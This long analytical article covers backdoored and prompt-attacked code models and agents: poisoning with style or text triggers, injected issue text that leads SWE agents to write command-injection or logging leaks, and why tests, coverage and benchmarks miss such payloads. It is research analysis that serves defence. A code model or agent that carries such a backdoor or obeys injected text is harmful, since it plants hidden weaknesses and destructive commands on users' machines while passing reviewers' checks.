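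Finally, code can give the right answer but use far too much time or memory, which an attacker might exploit to make a service unavailable. It would still pass a test with a small input and a generous time limit, so testers need to measure time and memory, preferably on large inputs. A program that becomes slow only on certain inputs is harder to find than an endless loop like the one Yang and colleagues used.

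A payload can belong to more than one of these groups. Chen and colleagues' list of weaknesses includes deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for each other indefinitely. Their attack confines such weaknesses to unusual inputs, so a test that measures running time would reveal a deadlock only if it used one of those inputs. To detect a payload, a check has to both trigger the behaviour and measure what goes wrong.

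### The chance that random tests reach a rare behaviour

A simple calculation shows how easily a rare behaviour escapes random tests. Suppose that it occurs on a fraction p of all inputs and that a tester draws n inputs independently at random. One test misses the behaviour with probability 1 − p. All n tests miss it with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one test reaches it is therefore:

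1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each random test has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the payload, 1,000 tests have about a 0.1% chance of triggering it at least once. While the chance is this small, it grows almost in proportion to the number of tests, so 10,000 tests would raise it only to about 1%. The tester would need about 693,000 tests for an even chance and about 4.6 million for a 99% chance. If Dijkstra's 27-bit multiplier were wrong for a single pair of numbers, a million random tests would have about one chance in 18 billion of finding the error.

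Larger test suites are much better at catching ordinary mistakes than hidden behaviour. HumanEval has about 8 tests per problem and HumanEval+ about 764. If the test inputs were chosen at random, an error affecting 1% of inputs would have about an 8% chance of appearing with 8 tests and more than a 99.9% chance with 764. A behaviour that occurs on one input in a million would have less than a 0.1% chance of appearing even with 764 tests.

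By the same formula, if a behaviour occurred on 0.3% of inputs, 1,000 random tests would trigger it at least once about 95% of the time. If all 1,000 tests pass, the tester has good evidence against behaviour at least that common, provided the tests would have detected it, but almost no evidence about anything much rarer.

*Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a book on software that does several things at once, applies the same reasoning to bugs that appear only in some runs. If a bug causes a failure in 1% of runs, a programmer needs 458 runs for a 99% chance of seeing it. A test aimed at the suspected cause might raise the failure rate to 30%, which reduces the number of runs needed to 13. Similarly, a tester who suspects that quotation marks cause trouble in a database lookup needs to try only one well-chosen name, so an attacker benefits when the tester doesn't know what to suspect.

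Fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically generated inputs, makes n much larger. *STADS* (2018) proposes a statistical method for estimating the risk that remains after fuzzing has found no vulnerability, by estimating the probability that the next generated input will reveal something new. The paper also quotes a conjecture by Hamlet and Voas that reliability beyond 100 million runs without failure will probably remain impossible to test. By the formula above, that many random runs would have only a 1% chance of reaching a behaviour that occurs on one input in ten billion.

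These figures depend on how the tester generates inputs. Random characters may almost never trigger a payload that responds to one particular word, while a list of common words may trigger it easily. The estimate in *STADS* is likewise about the next input from the fuzzer, but an attacker can choose an input that the fuzzer would almost never generate. A test that does trigger the payload can still pass if it compares only returned values and the harm is a side effect.

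### Code that no test runs

The calculation assumes that testers can observe the program only from outside. Dijkstra argued that they should also use what they know about its structure, and code coverage, a widely used measurement, does this. A coverage tool records which lines execute while the tests run, and many tools also record which branches are taken. The tool then reports any of these lines or branches that no test reached.

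Consider a function that calculates a delivery charge, with a mistake in it:

```python
def delivery_charge(weight, country):
    if country == "Iceland":
        return 0
    return 5 + 2 * weight
```

If a function that calculates delivery charges has a branch that runs `return 0` for Iceland, tests that use only French addresses will still pass. Whether testers find the free deliveries depends on how many other countries they try. A coverage report can show the problem without a test for Iceland, because it lists `return 0` as a line that never ran. An attacker who chooses a rarer trigger makes the payload less likely to run during the tests, but more likely to appear in the coverage report.

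Aviation engineers use coverage for a similar purpose. They derive tests from the software's written requirements, then check which parts of the code those tests execute. Code that no test executes may indicate a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody requested. A report from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes this analysis as a way to measure how complete the tests are and to help show that the software has no unintended function.

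Chen and colleagues suggest checking AI-generated patches by requiring tests to cover the new branches or by inspecting new paths through the program. They propose this for future work and do not report how well it would perform. A coverage report limited to the lines a patch adds would be easier to use, because mature projects often have many old lines that no test runs. It would also leave less code to read. The patches Chen and colleagues measured average 764 lines, and the longest has 19,702.

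Coverage cannot reveal every payload. The two tests for the unsafe database lookup run all of its lines, so its coverage is 100%. A side effect that happens on every call also counts as covered. Even a fault that depends on the input may not have its own line for the tests to miss. For example, every test runs every line of the function that returns the elements two lists share, but the order is wrong only for some lists.

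Tests can also run a line without checking its result. A programmer could call `delivery_charge` with Iceland and never compare the result with the correct charge, which would remove the coverage warning without fixing the mistake. For the same reason, the small test suite that Liu and colleagues chose for its branch coverage accepted wrong programs that their full suite rejected. Coverage is therefore most useful against hidden behaviour that has its own code, if somebody examines the lines that the tests didn't run.

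### Payloads written by people

People were writing programs that pass their tests and still carry a payload long before code models existed. The *FAQ* of the Underhanded C Contest, a C programming competition, explains that it followed a 2004 contest that asked for a simple program that counted votes correctly except on election day. Such a program would pass tests run on any other day. A professor at Binghamton University started the Underhanded C Contest in 2005, partly to show what these techniques can do and what makes them possible.

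The Underhanded C Contest (2015) had a constraint much like SWExploit's. In its scenario, two imaginary countries have agreed to dismantle nuclear warheads, and inspectors need a program that compares a warhead's radiation measurement with a reference pattern. To protect military secrets, the program outputs only "yes" or "no". Contestants had to write a comparison function that sometimes accepts a fake warhead, under conditions the host country could arrange.

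The rules required the function to "correctly and consistently" reject measurements that didn't match the reference, with false matches only in unusual circumstances. Entries earned more points if those circumstances were easy to arrange and unlikely to occur by accident. These rules were stricter than a fixed test suite, because the function had to behave properly on practically any input an inspector might try.

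The code also had to look harmless to a human reader. The organiser gave more points for short, readable code and for faults that would look like innocent mistakes if someone found them. Contestants explained their trick in a separate file, so that the judges could first read the code without knowing what was wrong with it. NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and other threats, was the contest's partner that year. Its *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* quotes the organiser's description of the winning entry as "completely innocent, simple, short and readable". The result shows that skilled people can meet both demands in a short program, but not how often they succeed or whether a code model could do the same on request.

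In the contest, judges looked for the fault, and the authors eventually explained it. The backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools used on many Linux systems, was discovered because it slowed other software. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that someone had put malicious code into two releases of the package. It affected OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers, because some Linux distributions had modified OpenSSH so that it indirectly loaded the XZ library. Freund had not yet established exactly what the code allowed, but thought it probably gave an outsider some form of access or a way to run commands.

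Logins apparently still worked. When Freund traced one through the affected system, the malicious code ran briefly, then called the usual security library, presumably to carry out the normal check. When he tried to log in with a nonexistent username, he got the same refusal message with or without the backdoor, so a functional test of that refusal would have passed either way.

Refusing a login took 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it. Freund, who described himself as neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer, had noticed over several weeks that logins used a lot of processor time. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. In some configurations the malicious code had caused crashes, and a later release included changes meant to prevent them.

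The delay did not appear at first when Freund started the login service by hand instead of through the system's usual startup software, and he suspected that this was a deliberate obstacle to analysis. A timing test in the wrong environment could have missed it. When he published his findings, most of the Linux distributions that had adopted the affected versions had done so only in pre-release editions.

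## What an attack does to a model's ordinary work

An attacked code model's ordinary performance is how well it does on tasks where the attacker wants no payload. A drop in that performance can expose the attack, as slow logins exposed the XZ backdoor. If it drops far enough that users leave, the attacker has no further chance to insert a payload.

An attack can make a model worse at ordinary tasks in two main ways. Text added to a request may lead the model away from what the programmer wanted. Retraining changes weights that the model uses for every task, so training it to produce the payload can weaken unrelated skills. Attack papers therefore report pass@k, or another score on ordinary tasks, before and after the attack.

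### Text added to every request

INSEC, the plug-in attack by Jenko and colleagues, adds the same short text, aimed at one type of weakness, to every completion request. Requests to sort a list and to query a database both get it, because working out which requests matter could slow the tool down. An automatic search generates candidate texts and ranks them only by how often they lead to vulnerable completions, so any working code the model still produces is a side effect.

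To measure vulnerable output, the researchers chose 16 types of weakness from the CWE list, each in one of five languages (Python, JavaScript, Ruby, Go and C/C++). They assembled 12 completion tasks for each type and kept four for the final test, 64 in all. A programmer could complete each task safely or unsafely. The researchers drew 100 completions per task and checked them with CodeQL, a static analyser that searches code for patterns described in queries. They ran only the queries for the weakness in question, which reduces false alarms. They inspected 50 samples by hand and judged CodeQL's reports to be 98% accurate.

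To test the model's ordinary work, the researchers adapted HumanEval. They deleted one line from a correct solution, asked the model to fill the gap and ran the problem's tests on the result. HumanEval is a Python benchmark, so GPT-4 wrote solutions in the other languages, and the researchers kept only those that passed the tests. The final evaluation used about 600 of these tasks, with 40 completions each.

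The attack made vulnerable completions much more common on every engine, raising their share by around 50 percentage points overall and by up to 60. For GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, an OpenAI model, the share rose from 22% to 73%. These percentages count all completions on the security tasks, whether or not the code would pass a test. On the ordinary tasks, the pass rate fell by less than 22% in relative terms on the worst-affected engine. It hardly changed for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and GitHub Copilot, the strongest engines in the study.

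The size of the loss depends a good deal on how many attempts the model gets. On the C++ and JavaScript tasks, with human-written reference solutions, the smallest model, StarCoder-3B, had a pass ratio of 78.0% with one attempt and 99.8% with ten. The other open models scored between 87% and 95% with one attempt and close to 100% with ten. These results only partly support the claim that stronger engines lose less. Of the three sizes of StarCoder2, the largest did best with one attempt, at 94.6%, but the smallest (89.5%) did slightly better than the middle one (87.0%).

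Filling in one missing line is also a limited test, because most of the program is already written. Jenko and colleagues therefore tried 333 examples from RepoBench, a benchmark in which the model predicts the next line in a real project, and compared each prediction with the original line instead of running the code. Similarity fell by 8.1% on average and by at most 16.2%. GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, whose HumanEval score had barely fallen, reproduced the exact original line about 12% less often than before. A different line may work just as well, so the drop doesn't prove damage, but it shows that the attack changed the model's ordinary output more than the HumanEval result suggests.

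In tests on StarCoder-3B, an attack text of one token was too short to succeed. Five tokens worked well, and longer texts of up to 40 tokens worked about equally well. At 80 tokens, the model wrote both vulnerable code and working code less often.

To target several weaknesses at once, an attacker has to join the texts for each one, which makes the attack text longer. Jenko and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, averaging results over 24 combinations for each number of weaknesses. Ordinary performance declined as the text grew. With four weaknesses, the model still produced a lot of vulnerable code and passed most of the tests it had passed before. With all 16, the vulnerability rate was almost twice that of the unattacked model. If the unattacked rate was again about 22%, the rate under attack was somewhat less than 44%, compared with 73% for an attack on one weakness. The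 attack is therefore much less effective when the attacker doesn't know what the victim will be programming and has to target many weaknesses.

These engines are now old. Jenko and colleagues used Copilot as it was in June 2024 and the 0914 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, and the open models (StarCoder, CodeLlama and StarCoder2) date from 2023 and 2024. All of them completed code at the cursor, whereas an agent runs tests and revises its own work. The researchers suggest extending the attack to agents but did not try it.

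### Early poisoning attacks

Research on poisoned code models started with a looser idea of ordinary performance. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) attacked a completion tool based on GPT-2, an early language model. In one version, they retrained the finished model to recommend an insecure encryption setting or an outdated security protocol, but only in one chosen project. They tried this on three projects, and in each the insecure option went from never being the top suggestion to always being the top suggestion.

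The measure of ordinary performance was how often the programmer's actual choice appeared among the model's first five suggestions. After the attack, this rate fell from 92.6% to between 91.1% and 91.6%. Agreement with a programmer is a reasonable test of a tool that completes single names, but nobody ran the resulting code.

The attack could also have made the model look safer to someone who checked it on unrelated projects. In those projects, the model attacked to recommend the outdated protocol gave that protocol an average probability of 0.7%, compared with 12.4% for the clean model. The comparison covered only four files.

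In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) added HumanEval to check whether poisoned models could still write ordinary code that passed tests. They poisoned 160 of the 80,000 files (0.2%) used to train a 350-million-parameter CodeGen model. They counted an attack as successful if any of the model's first ten suggestions contained the payload, and did not test whether the suggestion worked. An existing method succeeded on about 42% of prompts, averaged over four weaknesses and three stages of training. TrojanPuzzle, which keeps part of the payload out of the training data, succeeded on about 20%.

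Those rates are hard to compare with later ones. Ten suggestions give the attacker ten chances to succeed, and the researchers reported the best result from three temperature settings. The unattacked model also produced one of the four weaknesses on 12.5% of the relevant prompts and another on 2.5%, so poisoning didn't cause every success.

More training sometimes weakened the backdoor. In one of the four trials, TrojanPuzzle's success rate fell from 52.5% after two passes over the training data to 17.5% after ten, even though the data still contained the poisoned files.

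### Poisoned models in 2026

The next attack uses far more poison, because the attacker trains the model privately and then publishes it. Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (*Poison with Style*, 2026) worked mainly with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which they describe as the best open model for writing code in May 2025. The trigger is the formatting style of the programmer's existing code, so the attacker doesn't have to add anything to a request. They first trained the model on ordinary code in several styles, then taught it the payload with a dataset that was half poisoned and half benign.

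Tran and colleagues trained a separate model for each of five weaknesses. The table gives the share of triggered requests for which CodeQL found the target weakness, whether or not the code worked. These requests came from real scripts that did relevant work, such as handling files or querying a database. The last two columns give pass@1 on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of short Python problems.

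| Target weakness | Vulnerable output when triggered | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0% to 4.2% | 85.4% | 90.5% |
| Improper input validation | 90.9% | 80.0% | 83.6% |
| Path traversal | 64.8% | 80.5% | 84.4% |
| Operating-system command injection | 80.9% | 79.9% | 80.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 95.2% | 82.9% | 83.9% |
| SQL injection | 35.3% | 73.8% | 82.0% |

Tran and colleagues report in their abstract that the first of these attacks lowers pass@1 by less than 5%. Their results show drops of 5.4 and 6.9 percentage points for that model, and an average drop of 6.8 points across all five models and both benchmarks. The model trained to produce SQL injection lost 11.6 points on HumanEval, or 19 of its 164 problems. That model also had the lowest attack success rate, while the cross-site scripting model had the highest and lost the least on HumanEval. Among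 these five models, at least, greater damage to ordinary work did not mean a more successful attack.

Pass@k also does not measure changes in the security of ordinary code. Without the trigger, the cross-site scripting model still produced that weakness in 9.5% of the relevant real scripts, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The increase was smaller for three of the other models, and the SQL injection model produced its weakness slightly less often than the original model did. A company that routinely scans its code might notice such an increase even if every program passed its tests.

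A programmer probably wouldn't notice a loss of five points. If a model's true success rate fell from 85% to 80%, a person would need to try about 900 tasks with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Fewer than 200 tasks with each version would be enough to detect a fall as large as the SQL injection model's on HumanEval. But a programmer who downloads an unfamiliar model will compare it with its competitors, not with an earlier version, so any loss that leaves the model competitive is acceptable to the attacker.

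Some of the loss may also come from the extra training itself, not the poison. Tran and colleagues compared the poisoned models with the original, which had no extra training. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which small open coding models lost about five points on agent tasks after further training on clean data. Ye and colleagues require a fairer comparison, with a model that has had the same training without the poison.

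In Kerkoporta, the payload is a command that a coding agent runs on the user's computer, and the harm does not depend on anyone accepting the agent's code. Syros and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, to run such a command when a trigger appeared in material the agent was reading. They tried commands that delete the user's files, leak data or give an outsider access to the machine.

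The training data contained 25% or 50% as many poisoned examples as clean ones. Each poisoned example had a harmless counterpart, so at the higher setting poisoned examples made up about a quarter of all the training data. An attack counted as a success only if the command ran and had its intended effect. On tasks like those in training, the attack succeeded in at least 85.9% of triggered trials at either setting. In five unfamiliar projects, it succeeded in 32.7% to 63.4% of trials at the lower setting and in 84.1% to 94.8% at the higher one.

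Teaching the models this behaviour made them worse at ordinary tasks. Syros and colleagues then briefly trained them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving tasks. The next table shows results for the data-leaking attack at both stages, at the higher poison setting. The middle columns give average scores on two agent benchmarks without the trigger. TerminalBench-Lite tests agents on tasks they carry out by typing commands.

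| Model and stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success in unfamiliar projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, original | 31.0% | 42.9% | – |
| With backdoor | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, original | 40.9% | 54.3% | – |
| With backdoor | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

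The extra training left the backdoor intact in both models, unlike the long training in *TrojanPuzzle*. Further training on clean data may therefore not remove a backdoor from a downloaded model.

The recovery in ordinary performance is less convincing. Syros and colleagues write that attacked models can outperform the clean baseline, which would give people a reason to choose them. The smaller model did so on TerminalBench-Lite but remained two points below the original on SWE-bench Verified. The larger model stayed below the original on both benchmarks, and its seven-point loss on SWE-bench Verified did not shrink. If the benchmark's faulty tests affect both versions alike, the real gap is wider than the measured one.

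Many of the failures were timeouts. The larger model ran out of time on 46 SWE-bench tasks before the attack and on 92 after the backdoor training. With timed-out runs excluded, its final score on TerminalBench-Lite is 57.8%, compared with 51.3% for the original. But this compares the models on different sets of tasks, and the slower model's set probably has fewer hard ones. Users would also notice an agent that often fails to finish. The attacked model also received reinforcement learning that the original did not, so an honest developer could perhaps have made the same gains without a backdoor.

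An attacker can also leave the model's weights unchanged. In *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) hid malicious rules in the instructions of customised assistants built on four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Averaged over the four models, a cross-site scripting payload appeared in 88.7% of triggered cases, whether or not the code worked. Average pass@1 on ordinary tasks was 71.5% with the malicious instructions and 68.8% with a harmless instruction.

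### Triggers that leave a program's meaning unchanged

Poisoning often involves editing a code sample to add the trigger. Ye and colleagues call an edit semantically neutral if it changes the program's text and grammatical structure but leaves it functionally identical. Tran and colleagues can use formatting as a trigger because changing a program's layout without changing what it computes meets this definition.

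The requirement is stricter than it may seem, because the two programs have to agree on every input. Consider a condition that checks whether the first number in a list is greater than five:

```python
if items and items[0] > 5:     # an empty list is safely skipped
if items[0] > 5 and items:     # an empty list causes a crash
```

Both lines contain the same two checks and give the same result for any non-empty list of numbers. For an empty list, Python stops after the first check in the upper line, but in the lower line it tries to read an item that doesn't exist. Swapping the checks therefore changes the code's behavior, but a test suite without an empty list wouldn't detect the change.

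Researchers do not always check that poisoned samples still behave as the original code did. Schuster and colleagues discarded poisoned files that no longer parsed, but this check misses files that still parse and behave differently. If the model learns faulty code from those files, its ordinary performance could suffer. An edit that preserves behaviour avoids this harm, but the retraining itself may still make the model less capable.

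### Good scores on separate tasks

Most of these studies, including the one on INSEC, measure vulnerability on one set of tasks and functional correctness on another, so high scores on both don't show that the vulnerable code works.

For GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, 73% of completions on the security tasks were vulnerable, and the pass ratio on the ordinary tasks was about 100%. Because these figures come from different tasks, the share of security-task completions that were both vulnerable and working could be anything from 0% to 73%. If functional tests had been run on those same completions and 80% had passed, at least 53% would have been both vulnerable and working, even if all of the 20% that failed were vulnerable.

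Many of the vulnerable completions probably do work. Jenko and colleagues chose tasks that can be done either securely or insecurely, and they note that many weaknesses are common in the code that models learn from. An unsafe database query, for example, usually gives the right answer for ordinary names.

A high score on ordinary tasks is weaker evidence than it appears that an attacked model still writes working code. Jenko and colleagues suggest that capable models do well on these tasks because they can ignore the added text where security isn't at stake. On security tasks, the attack succeeds only when the model follows that text, so the ordinary score measures the model when the attack has the least influence on its code. The same problem applies to poisoned models, because researchers test their ordinary performance without the trigger, when the backdoor is inactive.

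The poisoning studies only partly check the triggered output. Tran and colleagues report that, before they applied any defence, 99% of the code from their poisoned models compiled, but this is weak evidence that the code did what the programmer wanted. Syros and colleagues went further in one respect by confirming that the harmful command took effect. For two of their three payloads, they also trained the agent to finish the user's task afterwards, but their attack success rate counts a trial as a success even if the agent never finishes the task.

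## Working code and a payload in the same output

To find out whether payloads arrive inside working code, researchers have to run the tests on an output and check that same output for the payload. In several studies of bug-fixing agents, researchers do this by attacking an agent on a SWE-bench task, running the project's tests on the patch it writes, and checking that patch for the weakness the attacker wanted.

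### Joint success and conditional vulnerability

Suppose researchers attack an agent on N tasks and collect one patch per task. P of the patches pass the tests, and B of them both pass the tests and contain the payload. The joint success rate is B/N, the share of attacked tasks on which the attacker gets both. The conditional vulnerability rate is B/P, the share of passing patches that contain the payload. With one patch per task, pass@1 is P/N, so multiplying it by the conditional rate cancels P:

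P/N × B/P = B/N

The joint success rate therefore equals pass@1 times the conditional vulnerability rate. Pass@1 here means the agent's pass rate during the attack, which may differ from its usual one.

Peng, Song and colleagues (2026) report all three numbers in *When "Correct" Is Not Safe*. In one experiment, they attacked SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model edit and test a project's code, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The attack aimed to introduce CWE-538, the weakness of putting sensitive information in a file that people without permission can read. Across 71 tasks, Pass@1 was 91.5% and the conditional rate was 61.5%, for a joint success rate of 56.3%. These percentages correspond to 65 passing patches, 40 of which contained the weakness.

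A maintainer reviewing a patch that has passed its tests needs the conditional rate, because failed patches have already been excluded, while an attacker deciding whether to file a bug report needs the joint rate. Attacks can rank differently on the two rates. With the same model and target, the OpenHands agent had a higher conditional rate (71.4%) than SWE-agent but a slightly lower joint rate (55.6%), because fewer of its patches passed.

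Papers also use "attack success rate" for different rates. Peng and colleagues use it for the joint rate, while Chen and colleagues use it for the share of all patches that contain the payload, including patches that fail their tests.

### Payloads that came out broken

In an earlier study, *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) poisoned a completion model with an attack called CodeBreaker and counted how often the payload came out broken. They read 10,800 completions that the model wrote when the trigger was present, covering three versions of one payload. Of these, 3,666 were related to the payload, and in 216 of those 3,666 (5.9%) the payload did not function. The attack failed far more often because the model wrote no payload at all, which happened in about two thirds of the completions.

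They repeated the experiment with a different weakness and found 238 non-functional payloads among 3,317 (7.2%). The table combines the two experiments.

| What was wrong with the payload | Completions |
|---|---|
| Right structure, but wrong names or keywords | 194 |
| Words from the payload used in unrelated code | 160 |
| End of the payload missing | 96 |
| Another part of the payload missing | 4 |

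The version that needed the most text failed most often, in 15.4% of cases in the first experiment and 11.4% in the second. The other two versions failed in 1.8% to 7.1% of cases. Yan and colleagues limited each completion to 128 tokens and attribute many of the missing endings to this limit, so some of the failures come from the experiment's settings.

All four categories describe damage to the payload, and the researchers judged that damage by reading the code. A completion with an intact payload could still have failed to do what the programmer wanted, so these figures are not joint success rates.

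### Bug fixes that contain a weakness

Peng and colleagues checked whether the same patch both worked and contained a vulnerability. They tested all 12 pairings of three agents (Mini-SWE-Agent, SWE-agent and OpenHands) and four models (Qwen3-Coder, Kimi K2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4) on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The attacker could only add text to the issue, and submitted it once without seeing how the agent responded. Each attack targeted one of four weaknesses from the CWE list.

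A patch first had to pass SWE-bench's tests. Qwen3-Coder then judged whether it contained the weakness, based on the patch, up to 50 lines of code on either side of each change, and the official description of the weakness. Qwen3-Coder was also one of the four models under attack, so it judged its own patches in three of the 12 pairs.

Even without an attack, the judge found at least one of the four weaknesses in 4.3% to 6.0% of the passing patches from Mini-SWE-Agent, depending on the model. For the other two agents, the range was 0% to 4.1%.

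With the attack, the results depended heavily on the target:

| Target weakness | Joint success across the 12 pairs | Median pair | Pairs with no success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information in an accessible file (CWE-538) | 15.0% to 56.3% | 39.8% | 0 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 0% to 27.4% | 4.4% | 5 |
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 0% to 13.8% | 1.6% | 3 |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 0% to 2.8% | 0.4% | 6 |

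These are strict rates, which count an attack as successful only if the patch contains the weakness the attack targeted. Peng and colleagues also report a relaxed rate, which accepts any of the four weaknesses. Their highest relaxed rate, and the highest figure they report, was 62.9% for SWE-agent with GPT-5 mini. The strict rate for that pair was 50.0% on CWE-538.

The relaxed rate also appears to combine the four separate attacks, counting a task once if any of them succeeded on it. SWE-agent with GPT-5 mini had 62 tasks, and the strict rates correspond to 31 successes for CWE-538, 17 for cross-site scripting, 2 for code injection and none for SQL injection. The relaxed rate corresponds to 39 tasks, which is consistent with this reading because it is more than any one attack achieved but less than their total of 50. An attacker who files a single report can try only one of the four attacks,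 so the strict rate is the better guide to their chance of success.

Peng and colleagues attribute the gap between the weaknesses to how natural each request looks. The CWE-538 attack asks for extra logging, which seems harmless because agents often add log messages when they debug. Running arbitrary text as code, by contrast, is a well-known danger that agents are trained to avoid.

The projects may also explain part of the gap. Any function can write a log message, but a database query or a web page would be out of place in SymPy, the mathematics library. A request for SQL injection may therefore fail because the task gives the agent nowhere sensible to put it.

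The wording of the request probably matters too. Peng and colleagues tried six more weaknesses on Mini-SWE-Agent with Qwen3-Coder and Kimi K2. One of them, CWE-200, is a broad category for exposing sensitive information. Its joint success rates were only 1.3% and 1.0%, compared with 15.0% and 38.9% for CWE-538 with the same agent and models. Both weaknesses involve leaking information, so the kind of harm alone can't account for the difference.

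The judge may have flagged CWE-538 too readily. Whether a log message is a leak depends on what the program logs and who can read the file, and a patch with 50 lines of context often doesn't show either. But the attack clearly changed what the agents wrote. In the main experiment, the same judge found CWE-538 in at most 5.6% of each pair's passing patches without the attack and in at least 21.7% with it. In another experiment, with Mini-SWE-Agent and Qwen3-Coder, the attack doubled the joint rate from 9.5% to 19.0%. It is less clear how many of the log messages would have exposed anything important.

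Peng and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are easier to attack, because they follow instructions better. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest average joint rate of the four models, at 14.0%, but nearly all of that comes from CWE-538, where the attack asks for extra logging. Sonnet 4 averaged 54.7% on CWE-538 across the three agents, the highest of the four models. On the other three weaknesses it averaged about 0.5%, which was among the lowest rates and much less than Kimi K2's 4.3%.

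Another experiment tested whether the attack works by misleading the agent before it writes the patch. The researchers recorded an agent's steps on a clean issue, added the attacker's request to the issue text, and replayed the clean steps until the agent was about to edit the code. The model then continued by itself. For Kimi K2 on CWE-538, the joint rate was 47.5% with the replayed steps and 54.2% in a normal attack. For Qwen3-Coder, the rates were 25.0% and 19.0%.

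Peng and colleagues attribute this to contamination of the model's internal state, but acknowledge that they did not examine that state. The model may have read the attacker's request, which was still in the conversation, when it wrote the patch. This simpler explanation fits the results equally well.

The conditional rate generally fell as the number of calls to the model rose, although the researchers had expected longer tasks to give an agent more opportunities to write something unsafe. They suggest that difficult bugs leave the agent less freedom in how it writes the fix. A single request in the first message might also have less influence in a long conversation.

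The choice of tasks raises all of these joint rates. Peng and colleagues attacked an agent only on tasks it had already solved with the same model when not under attack. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 had solved 71 of 100 sampled tasks, and the attack succeeded on 40 of those 71 (56.3%). If the attack would have failed on the other 29, the joint rate for the whole sample would be 40%.

### Command injection in bug fixes

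SWExploit, the attack by Chen and colleagues, produced much higher conditional rates with a different payload. The main experiment used CWE-78, operating-system command injection, which can let an outsider run commands on the machine. The researchers used tasks from SWE-bench Lite to test SWE-agent and the smaller mini-SWE-agent with five models each, and a third agent, ExpeRepair, with two.

SWExploit keeps the harmful behaviour separate from the behaviour that ordinary tests exercise. It also revises the bug report up to ten times in response to the agent's patches, so its results apply to a more persistent attacker than the one Peng and colleagues studied.

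The attack had little effect on how many bugs the agents fixed. Average pass@1 over the 12 pairs was 34.5% without the attack and 30.5% with it. The largest fall was ten percentage points, from 40% to 30% for mini-SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 26% to 16% for SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Pass@1 did not change in three pairs.

Among the patches that passed, 71% to 91% contained the payload according to a static check. The researchers then ran patches with inputs meant to trigger the payload, using a harmless command that creates a directory. The payload worked in 10% to 73% of the passing patches. The table shows the results for mini-SWE-agent. The last two columns contain joint success rates, which the paper does not list and which are calculated here by multiplying pass@1 under attack by the conditional rates.

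| Model | Pass@1 without attack | Pass@1 with attack | Passing patches with payload | Passing patches with working payload | Joint success | Joint success, working payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 17% | 75% | 33% | 13% | 6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42% | 41% | 80% | 10% | 33% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% | 48% | 78% | 53% | 37% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 30% | 74% | 46% | 22% | 14% |
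| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11% | 11% | 91% | 73% | 10% | 8% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest conditional rate, 91%, but it fixed the fewest bugs, passing the tests on only 11% of tasks. An attacker would therefore have obtained a passing patch with the payload on about one task in ten. Claude Sonnet 4 had a lower conditional rate but produced passing patches with the payload nearly four times as often. Across all 12 pairs, this joint rate ranged from 8% to 39%, or from 4% to 25% if the payload also had to work.

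These percentages are lower than the highest ones in the study by Peng and colleagues, partly because the denominator of Chen and colleagues' pass@1 includes the many tasks that the agents couldn't solve even without an attack. The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models solve more of these tasks, which would raise the joint rate if the conditional rate stayed the same.

### Flagged, reachable and exploitable

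The gap between 80% and 10% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from two different standards of proof. For example, a static analyser will flag the unsafe database lookup, which pastes a user's name into a command, wherever it appears in a project. But the function can't do any harm if no other code calls it. If other code calls it only with names from a fixed list inside the program, the function is reachable, but an attacker still can't exploit it. It becomes exploitable when an attacker can pass it a hostile name, and researchers demonstrate this by supplying such a name and observing the result.

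In the static check, Chen and colleagues counted a patch as vulnerable only if Bandit flagged it and other code called the vulnerable function, but that calling code might itself never run. Their runtime test is stronger evidence, and it probably undercounts working payloads. The researchers describe the measured rate as a lower bound because agents write patches in unpredictable ways and the test used only a limited set of hand-made inputs. With SWE-agent, the payload worked in 39% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's passing patches, so the 10% with mini-SWE-agent may reflect inputs that did not suit that agent's code.

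*CyberForge* (2026), a project that creates vulnerable programs for training security agents, found an even wider gap. In one experiment, a simple agent tried to insert flaws into real software. Its changes compiled and passed the unit tests in 68.2% of attempts, but none passed validation. A more elaborate procedure raised the pass rate to 77.6% for compilation and unit tests and to 7.5% for validation. The most common reason for failure was an input that didn't trigger the intended flaw. A flaw that fails validation may still be real, since a better input might trigger it. But the result suggests it is far easier to write code that looks vulnerable and passes the tests than code an attacker can demonstrably use.

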